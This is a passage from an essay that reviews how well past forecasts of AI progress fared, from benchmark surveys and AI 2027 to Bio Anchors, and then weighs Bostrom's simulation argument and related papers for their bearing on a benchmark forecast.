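Many of LEAP's current questions will take years to score. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tenth wave, covers matters such as life expectancy. Even near-term questions can resolve in ways that surprise readers. In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey ended, the US government suspended foreign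 nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### When forecasters did get the benchmarks right

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted where five benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Most were recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts.

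| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. This was partly lucky timing, since OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. Anyone who answered after that had a much better starting point. But the forecasters also expected large gains on benchmarks where o3 gave them no help, such as OSWorld. Their forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI read some participants' written reasons and found people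 arguing from how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's income multiplied by 12), but the total was $30.4 billion. Here, extrapolating the trend would still have given too low a forecast. Many reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from an up-to-date starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

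The participants were unusual forecasters, since half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. That half scored about the same on the survey's predictions for 2025 as those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

### Mathematics

The largest misses are in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Todd, who scored many groups' forecasts in October 2026, reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 28 years before that.

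A median of 2054 still leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so the gap exaggerates how wrong the researchers were. A fair score would need the probability they gave to 2026, which was surely small. Forecasts made much later were also slow. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026. Only 17 people had answered, though, and the question requires an AI to solve the problem independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so some of the delay they expected may have been for publication.

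Some low-probability forecasts also scored well. AI solved no Millennium problem before July 2025, so the 1% median forecast on clearthis and Caracoa's question had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. About a year later, a similar forecast would have scored terribly.

Todd's own record is useful because he says why he went wrong. He expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, but it was at 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between that trend and the older one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

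Both mistakes came from misreading a trend. Todd's 7% forecast for a Millennium problem by December 2027 also had another cause. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having a new idea. No series of benchmark scores could have shown how wide that gap was. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy".

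### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known speculative scenario, is now old enough to check. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and become superhuman soon afterwards, and it includes many figures that readers can test.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction they calculated a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. The overall pace was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 in July 2026 after more data came in. At a pace of 0.65, an event the scenario places eight months after publication would take a little over twelve months.

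Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario had SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

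Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, so they had room to be lenient. To their credit, they led with the average across categories rather than the average across individual predictions, which would have been 0.75 in February. Todd's range of 70% to 90% isn't an independent check, since it comes from the same group.

A pace of 0.75 is roughly what someone with Scott Alexander's views should have predicted. Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which would mean he saw about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. The five had named 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

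It is also weak evidence about the speculative part. The scenario drew on trend extrapolation as well as war games and expert advice, and its 2025 chapters mostly continued existing trends. Its distinctive claim was that AI would start to speed up its own development. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Their scenario anticipated this speed-up better than their own forecasting model did. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%.

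### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists, saying it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The Ledger tested whether AI displaced radiologists, not whether it reads scans better than they do. But Hinton had drawn a conclusion about jobs, and a student who followed his advice would have given up a career in a growing profession.

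Company leaders have missed dates too. The Ledger marks as missed Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Amodei's forecast came closer to being right at his own company, which he could observe best. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding tool as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

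Todd suggests that when this group says something will happen in six months, forecasters should expect it in six to 18. His rule fits the last year and a half, but it would not have made Hinton's forecast about radiologists accurate, since they are still at work a decade later.

Longer arguments also have mixed records. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

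Cautious forecasters have done best on the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. But people bought and used AI faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. Optimists have most often gone wrong in predicting how AI's capabilities would affect the economy, so a benchmark score alone is weak evidence for a claim about unemployment.

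### Bio Anchors, and one bad input

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the most influential forecast of AGI in the early 2020s, combined trends with speculation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated how fast the computing power for training AI was growing. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power, since a method that needs half the computation is as good as twice the hardware. She then made five guesses at how much computing power AGI would need, some of them based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. At the growth rate she estimated, AI training would reach that amount in the 2050s.

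The speculative part of Cotra's forecast was how much computation AGI needs, which nobody knows. According to the essay, her guesses have held up, and so has the idea that progress would come mainly from computing power. She was also close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. She was wrong about algorithmic progress, assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate is 200%.

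An invented example shows how much this can distort a forecast. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of the best system in 2020, and physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, effective computing power grows 4.7-fold a year and reaches that level in 18 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it grows 10.8-fold a year and gets there in less than 12.

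Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. She acknowledged spending less time on this input than on the other main parts of her model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

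Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's original date about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this compares her forecast with newer ones, and not all forecasters now expect AGI sooner. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expects it in 2050. That is close to Cotra's original date, though LEAP's definition is demanding. AI must do better than about nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel has tended to underestimate benchmark progress, which is some reason to think its AGI date is too late as well, but the benchmarks can't show by how much.

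### Did speculation win?

Superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and it happened. Researchers expected a great mathematical breakthrough in the 2050s, and it came in 2026. These results don't show that forecasters should trust speculative arguments more, though some people conclude this because sober forecasters keep giving low odds to things that then happen.

But forecasters who read trends badly would produce the same surprises. A superforecaster who starts from how slowly most things change will give a low probability to a series doubling every few months, whether or not anyone's theory of an intelligence explosion is right. So we can't tell from the surprises which explanation is correct. To find out, we need cases where a careful trend reader and a believer in the scenario would have predicted different things.

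Few such cases exist so far. Forecasting FrontierMath in 2025 required no theory, since a crowd that expected steep gains was right to within a point. Experts predicting the 8-hour time horizon could have come closer just by using METR's slow trend. The Millennium problem is harder to explain this way, because forecasters following trends could not measure how far test questions were from new mathematics. Reading the trends better would have raised Todd's 7%, but it is hard to say by how much.

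In November, Lifland and colleagues reported the case that most favours speculative forecasters. *AI 2027* had named a mechanism for a speed-up caused by AI, which trend forecasters who ignored that mechanism had no reason to expect. But this is a single case, and it depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace was about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Forecasters should give the scenario more weight because of this case, but should not extend that weight to every other scenario that sounded extreme in 2025.

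### Remembered cases and repeated evidence

We are also more likely to hear about forecasts that came true. Of the five forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger settled by September 2026, the only hit was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. People still talk about that bet because it came true. Selection also makes optimists look worse. The Ledger picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold, so we can infer little about other forecasters from its 20% success rate.

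The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them, which makes its record more informative than a selective one. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. This tally doesn't include probabilities, so it can't show whether the forecasters' confidence was well judged, and forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions.

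Timing can also make long-range forecasts seem more prone to underestimation than they are. When AI reaches a score before 2030 that experts had forecast for 2030, as on LiveCodeBench Pro, we learn at once that they were too slow, but we can't confirm that a forecast for 2030 was too fast until that year. The long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore mostly be those that expected too little, even if just as many of the unresolved ones expect too much. This makes short-range results the better guide, and they also lean towards underestimation, though less dramatically.

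The tournament's four AI results may not amount to four separate surprises. If each group is treated as one forecaster, the experts gave the outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, a forecaster could multiply these likelihood ratios and conclude that the evidence favours the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1.

The four were far from independent, because all of them depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022. Someone who was wrong about that would have missed all four. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right figure is between that and the one that assumes independence, and probably nearer 3 to 1. Steinhardt's 2021 contest used two of the same benchmarks, and FrontierMath and the Millennium problem both measure progress in mathematics, so the long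 list of AI surprises should also count for less than its length suggests.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on human extinction to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

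Skill at forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to eighty, or it may carry over and 38 questions, many of them related, were too few to show it. More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and experts at 9%. For now, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible. Our forecaster can use these records to correct her benchmark forecast, but she has to examine the arguments about intelligence explosions and simulated worlds herself, because the records don't show whose judgment to trust on them.

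## Testing a hypothesis that leaves no trace: the simulation argument

A forecaster can base her credence in the simulation hypothesis only on arguments. Our forecaster has so far assumed that the hypothesis makes no difference to her benchmark question, but several writers have suggested reasons why it might, and she should consider them before returning to it.

### From computing power to three alternatives

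Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied a brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps down to the individual synapse. Many philosophers, though not all, accept this idea, which they call substrate-independence. Bostrom then asks what a civilization could do if it had most of the technology that physical laws allow, a stage he calls "posthuman".

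Bostrom argues that a technologically mature civilization could easily simulate its own ancestors. He estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and he estimates that simulating all their minds would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His own inputs multiply to about 15 times that, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run this simulation, which he calls an ancestor simulation, in a tiny fraction of a second. Simulating the physical environment would add little computation, since the simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

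The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

*f*sim = (*f*P × *f*I × *N*) / (*f*P × *f*I × *N* + 1)

Here *f*P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, *f*I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, and *N* is the average number that each interested civilization runs. The 1 stands for the original history. Suppose 1% of civilizations reach the posthuman stage, 1% of those are interested, and each interested civilization runs a million simulations. The product of the three terms is then 100, so 100 out of every 101 people are simulated. With a million simulations each, simulated people are in the minority only if fewer than one civilization in a million both reaches the posthuman stage and wants to run simulations.

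Bostrom concludes that at least one of these must be true:

- almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage
- almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations
- almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation

The original formula assumed that civilizations that run simulations have about as many people in their early histories as other civilizations do. If the others had vastly more people, unsimulated people could be in the majority even with many simulations running. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a fix for this gap in 2011.

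### Which observer are you?

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to turn the fraction of observers who are simulated into a credence. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be *x*. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 70% of people carry it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 70% confident that you carry it. He also points out that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins.

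Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that people with specific information about themselves should use it rather than general proportions. Bostrom had limited his principle to people without such information, so the dispute is about whether we have any.

*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2021) discusses one possible piece of evidence that we aren't simulated. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators could save much computing power by building only the inhabited part and faking the rest, so few simulated people would live in a vast, mostly lifeless universe. If we really know that we live in one, we have strong evidence that we aren't simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that we may know only that the universe looks vast and lifeless, and it would look that way to simulated people too. This reply should appeal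 to forecasters, because it gives the observation a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Another objection is that everything we know about computers comes from this world, and if this world is a simulation, the one outside may have quite different physics. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* answers that if we are in a simulation, then at least one civilization runs them and the last alternative on Bostrom's list is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the original argument holds. This answer defends the claim that at least one of the alternatives is true. But it doesn't make simulation any more probable than the others, because someone who relies on the evidence being sound has assumed that we are not in a simulation.

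### How much credence the argument supports

In 2003 Bostrom recommended dividing credence "roughly evenly" between the three alternatives, or about a third to the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. By 2025 he was more reticent, giving the hypothesis a "substantial probability" in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* but declining to name a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He has noticed that people who hear the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one.

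Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, prefers a longer list of things that could stop simulated people from outnumbering the rest. These "sim blockers", as he calls them, include the possibility that computers can't be conscious. In his book *Reality+*, he puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about 25% or more. He also has an argument for people who think this is far too high. Suppose you give a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10% chance that anyone would make many of them. If the two are independent, you still have a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. But a sceptic who gives each a 1% chance ends up at 0.01%, so the method mainly helps people work out what their own doubts imply.

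Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, treats the matter as a choice between two hypotheses. Either somebody runs simulations of conscious beings or nobody does, and he gives each a probability of one half. If nobody does, we certainly live in the original world. If somebody does, and there are *N* simulated worlds, the chance that ours is one of them is *N*/(*N* + 1). Averaging the two cases gives:

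probability that we are in a simulation = ½ × *N*/(*N* + 1)

If there is an even chance that simulated worlds exist, the probability that we live in one is 25% with one simulated world, 45% with nine, and 49.95% with 999, and it never reaches 50%. Kipping argues that people who call simulation a near-certainty have counted simulated worlds without asking whether any exist.

That is a fair criticism, but the 50% is what he started with. If he had given simulations a 10% chance of ever existing, the result would have been just under 10%, and he acknowledges that even odds may be too generous to such a complicated hypothesis. His figure is higher than Bostrom's one-third largely because he merges "civilizations die out" and "civilizations aren't interested" into one hypothesis and then splits the credence evenly. Someone who added "computers can't be conscious" as a fourth alternative could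 split it four ways and get a quarter. Scientific American's headline about 50–50 odds therefore comes from a decision about how to group the possibilities. The bland indifference principle doesn't support an even split either, because Bostrom applies it only to which observer you are, not to which theory of the world is true.

### An argument for near-certainty

Thomas argues for a much higher credence than any of these. He imagines someone who supposes that she is not simulated and asks how many simulated people there will be for each person like her. In his example, she assigns a 90% chance to none and a 10% chance to 100, so the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that, if she has no other relevant evidence, the odds that she is simulated must be at least 10 to 1.

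This follows from comparing three possibilities. She is nine times as likely to be in an original world where nobody runs simulations as in an original world with many simulations. If there are many simulations, she is 100 times as likely to be in one of them as in the original world. The weights are therefore 9, 1 and 100, so she has to put the chance that she is simulated at 100/110, or 91%, even though she started with only a one-in-ten chance that her descendants would run simulations.

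The proof is sound, but she can question its figures. She chose 90% and 10% before hearing the argument, when she assumed she wasn't simulated. She could now keep 90% on there being no simulations and divide only the remaining 10% in the ratio of 100 to 1.

| Possibility | Keeping the 9-to-1 ratio | Keeping 90% on no simulations |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 8.2% | 90% |
| Many simulations, and she is in the original world | 0.9% | 0.1% |
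| Many simulations, and she is in one | 90.9% | 9.9% |

The right-hand column has a drawback too. If she isn't simulated, she must now put the chance that her descendants will run simulations at about 0.1%, although she has learned nothing new about computers or her descendants. This is strange, but easier to accept than near-certainty that she lives in a simulation. Thomas's argument shows that her beliefs about the future and about her own situation must be consistent, but not which of them she should change.

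### The chipped mug

The simulation argument doesn't work in the simpler form people often give it, which is that our descendants will run enormous numbers of simulations of people like us, so we are probably in one of them.

Suppose a forecaster writes an account of history that includes both what she can see now, such as her mug with a chipped handle, and the billions of simulated people she expects her descendants to create. No record of the mug survives, so none of the simulated people has one quite like it. She can therefore identify herself in the account as the person with the mug, which means she isn't simulated if the account is right. If it's wrong, she has lost her reason for expecting the simulations.

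But it would be absurd to find the mug reassuring. If the simulators had copied it perfectly, she would have no idea where she was, and a chip in the china can hardly be enough to make her certain.

A better version of the argument starts from what the forecaster should have believed before she saw anything. Some possible worlds contain one original history and nine simulated ones. In some of these worlds, the person with the chipped mug lives in the original history, and in others she lives in one of the simulations. The mug is no more likely to be in the original than in any particular simulation, so each of the ten histories deserves equal credence, and seeing the mug doesn't change that. If the forecaster lives in a world of this kind, she is therefore 90% likely to be in a simulation.

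This only partly rescues the argument. It depends on a judgement about which imagined worlds are alike enough to deserve equal credence, and nobody has a good rule for that. Large numbers can also overwhelm the judgement. Suppose all the evidence indicated that nobody could ever run a simulation. Someone could still describe a world with a billion billion simulated people who all see that same evidence. Unless the forecaster considers such a world about a billion billion times less likely than the ordinary one, she has to conclude that she lives in it. The same reasoning would apply whatever she observed, so the facts about computing power that made the argument interesting would no longer matter. (Arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes have a similar weakness.) She can avoid this problem by refusing to compare worlds with different numbers of people, but then the argument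 gives her no way to decide how likely a world full of simulations is.

So the forecaster has good reason to accept that if simulated people like us vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated. Her credence that simulated people are so numerous is a guess. Suppose she settles on 30% for living in a simulation, which is close to Bostrom's even split among three possibilities.

### The same benchmarks either way

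If Bostrom is right that the simulation hypothesis predicts very little out of the ordinary, even a 30% chance that it is true should change forecasts very little. He argues that ordinary empirical study of our world is the best guide to how simulators have set it up, and that believing in them shouldn't stop anyone from making "plans and predictions for tomorrow". Chalmers goes further and holds that most of our everyday beliefs are true in a typical simulation, where tables really exist but are made of computation. On this view, METR's time horizons are real measurements of real AIs, and forecasters can extrapolate from them as before.

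But a simulation might be much smaller than the world it seems to contain. One critic asked Chalmers to imagine a simulation of a single city, with a false screen at its edge and invented news from everywhere else. If the forecaster lived in that city, the AI companies she follows might not exist. Chalmers doubts that such a simulation could stay small. A New Yorker who comes home from San Francisco remembers it in detail and can call the people she met there, so the simulators would have to simulate San Francisco too.

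Who is right about the simulation argument barely matters for the benchmark question. A published score will resolve that question, and even simulators who invent the news from California will have to invent a score that is consistent with earlier ones.

It is also possible that simulators like drama. If they tend to simulate exciting periods, rapid AI progress might be more common in simulations than outside them, and the likelihood ratio would no longer be 1. Suppose the forecaster's question now concerns a harder threshold, which she gives a 20% chance of falling by the end of 2027. If she thinks the chance is 22% in a simulation and 20% otherwise, her forecast becomes:

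0.30 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.206

To raise her forecast to 25%, she would have to put the chance at nearly 37% if we are in a simulation. She has no evidence that being in a simulation makes that much difference. She has also already counted some of the effect, because she is extending a trend observed in this world, and if simulators have been speeding up AI to make a good story, her data include the speed-up.

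### If the simulators switch it off

A simulation can end in a way that the original world can't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that simulators would switch off a simulation like ours before the forecaster's question closes, and that this is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. The chance that the threshold falls is then:

0.30 × 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.1994

The possibility of a shutdown lowers her forecast from 20% to 19.94%, but the change disappears if she counts only the cases in which someone is left to score the question. Someone will be left if she is in the original world or if the simulation keeps running, which has a probability of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.997. The threshold is reached in 0.1994/0.997, or exactly 20%, of those cases. A forecaster whose only aim is a good score should therefore ignore the possibility of a shutdown, along with any other disaster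 that would leave nobody to score the question and is no more likely with fast progress than with slow.

The result would be different if AI progress itself triggered the shutdown. Suppose simulators shut down every simulation in which AI was about to reach the threshold. The event could then happen only in the original world, with a probability of 0.14. Someone would remain to score the question in 94% of cases, so the forecast would be 0.14/0.94, or 14.9%. At a 30% credence in simulation, this is the lowest forecast that the threat of a shutdown can produce. If simulators ended only one in twenty of those simulations, the forecast would be about 19.8%.

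She therefore needs to know what might provoke the simulators. Bostrom suggested that heavy use of computing power could. Everything simulated people compute must ultimately run on the simulators' own machines, and a posthuman civilization might need too much computing power to keep going. If so, he wrote, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* adds that simulators could instead prevent a civilization from using too much computing power, or end the civilization without ending the people in it.

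Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, examines more carefully which kinds of computing would be dangerous. The danger arises when simulated people run ancestor simulations of their own, because the people in those simulations can do the same, and the demand for computing grows without limit. Programmers today usually stop a program that behaves like this. Ordinary computing is much less risky because the simulators could predict how much computation it needs, even for a giant computer that proves theorems.

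By this reasoning, a data centre that trains or runs AI is not an obvious trigger for a shutdown. Bostrom also regards our current computing power as negligible by posthuman standards. A forecaster answering a question about 2027 has little reason to think that a higher benchmark score would cause the simulation to be shut down. She would have more reason to worry if the question were about running the first ancestor simulation.

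### Margaret's program

Greene explores that later danger through an invented programmer, Margaret, who has written a program that will simulate her life so far millions of times. To stop simulations from nesting inside one another, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret starts the program. Margaret now has to decide whether to start it.

The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so she should expect them all to decide as she does. Greene gives starting the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and leaving it alone a value of 0 in either case. Suppose the program would simulate a million Margarets. If she starts it, the chance that she is the original is about one in a million, so the expected value is almost −1. If she leaves it alone, she can infer that the original Margaret probably did too, in which case the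 simulations don't exist.

This calculation treats her decision as evidence about who she is, an approach called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her decision would cause, and on some accounts she gets no stable answer. The more confident she is that she will start the program, the more confident she should be that starting it will kill her, and the more she wants not to start it. But once she is sure she won't start it, starting it looks safe again.

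Greene thinks we may be in much the same position as Margaret. If so, a careful civilization would never run ancestor simulations, and we would have a reason to believe that we are not in one. But a few careless civilizations could run enough simulations to undermine that reason. If every civilization survived and one in a thousand ran a million simulations, simulated histories would outnumber original ones by 1,000 to 1. Greene answers that careless civilizations would probably have destroyed themselves earlier with some other dangerous technology. He may be right, but his argument fails if even a tiny fraction of the survivors run simulations on that scale.

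Greene has a similar worry about experiments. Some physicists have proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. Finding nothing would tell us very little, because good simulators could hide the signs. Finding something might spoil the simulation for whoever was using it to study history, and they might switch it off. Greene compares this to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* agrees that it would probably be better not to run a decisive test, although it doubts that anyone could design one. Forecasters can argue about the hypothesis safely by comparison, since people in the original world would have the same arguments.

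### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Hanson (2001) argues that the simulation hypothesis should change how people behave. His starting point is hard to fault: if you give some probability to living in a simulation, and some of your actions would have different consequences there, that probability should influence what you do.

To work out the consequences, he looks at why people make simulations now. Some are for research, but he expects most historical simulations to be for entertainment, and these may cover only a few people for a short time. He imagines one that recreates a party at the turn of the millennium for a single guest from the future. A simulated person at that party would have no reason to save for retirement but a strong reason to keep the guest amused, because the simulation might end when he got bored.

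Hanson concludes from cases like this that, all else equal, you should live more for today and care less about other people, since many of them may be no more than crude programs. You should also be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep famous people interested in you. He adds that little of this applies if every simulation is a complete and faithful copy of human history, including its future. The advice would then matter only to people who care about influencing the world outside the simulation, or about what those outside think of them.

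His claim that the world is more likely to end soon is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the forecaster thinks a simulation like ours has a 1% chance of ending each year. The chance that it ends within 30 years is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that we live in a simulation, the overall chance is just under 8%. That would be a reason to save slightly less for retirement. But she made up the 1%, and a figure of 0.01% would reduce the overall chance to about 0.1%.

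The rest of the advice depends even more on guessing what simulators want, and different guesses lead to different advice. Simulators who want entertainment would reward dramatic behaviour. Simulators studying history would want people to behave as they did in the original, and Hanson himself says our world should look as much as possible like theirs did. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* describes his considerations as weak and partly offset by others. For life in a simulation, it recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals.

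### Living at an important time

Some people find the hypothesis more convincing because of when they live. If AI is about to transform the world, we live at one of the most important moments in history, which seems a suspicious coincidence. Simulators would presumably be more interested in such a moment than in an ordinary century, so living now may be evidence that we are in a simulation.

*The Simulation Argument FAQ* makes the same point about exceptional people. Somebody as prominent as Elon Musk might wonder why he, out of billions of people, should be in such a special position. If simulators run many partial simulations centred on famous people, then famous people have a large share of all human experiences, and he has an extra reason to think he is simulated, though the FAQ calls the logic of this kind of reasoning murky.

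The extra reason adds very little for someone who already accepts the simulation argument. Suppose a shopkeeper and a president both give a 60% chance that something prevents simulated people from outnumbering the rest. The other 40% goes to worlds full of simulations. If these contain 1,000 simulated shopkeepers for each original one, the shopkeeper's credence that he is simulated is 40% × 1,000/1,001, or 39.96%. If they contain a million simulated presidents for each original one, the president's credence is 39.99996%. Having a thousand times as many simulated counterparts raises the credence by only 0.04 of a percentage point. Living in an important century also adds little, because the general argument already accounts for nearly all the available credence.

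To get a bigger effect, the president would need a reason to lower the 60%. He could argue that he is more likely to find himself in an exceptional position if there are many simulations of exceptional people, but only by treating himself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, even though he already knows who he is and when he lives. The same assumption underlies the Doomsday argument, which is that our early place in history suggests humanity probably won't last long. Bostrom takes care not to rely on this assumption. Anyone who does must also accept the Doomsday argument's conclusion, which raises the chance that something prevents ancestor simulations, since there will be none if humanity dies out early.

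The forecaster could fully accept the argument from important times without changing her benchmark forecast, because that forecast doesn't depend on how likely she thinks it is that we live in a simulation.

### From AI progress back to the hypothesis

*The Simulation Argument FAQ* points out that we can also get indirect evidence about whether we live in a simulation by testing the other alternatives. If humanity approaches technological maturity with no great danger in sight, it becomes less likely that almost all civilizations die out before reaching it. The remaining alternatives, that mature civilizations don't run simulations and that we are living in one, both become more likely.

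Suppose the forecaster gives each alternative a probability of one third. Humanity then comes safely through a decade of rapid AI progress, which she considers half as likely if almost all civilizations die out as under either of the other alternatives. Her credence in that alternative falls to 20%, and the other two rise to 40% each. A serious AI disaster could have the opposite effect. So AI news can change her credence that we live in a simulation, but only as evidence about whether civilizations survive.

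If one thing is evidence about another, the reverse must also hold, so the simulation argument does have some bearing on AI forecasts over a long enough period. Someone who was sure that almost all civilizations die out would give lower odds to AI progress continuing for centuries. But Bostrom notes that this possibility doesn't imply that the end is near. Suppose it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that stops AI research before the end of 2027. A 20% forecast would then fall by 0.02 percentage points, which is far too little to matter to the forecaster.

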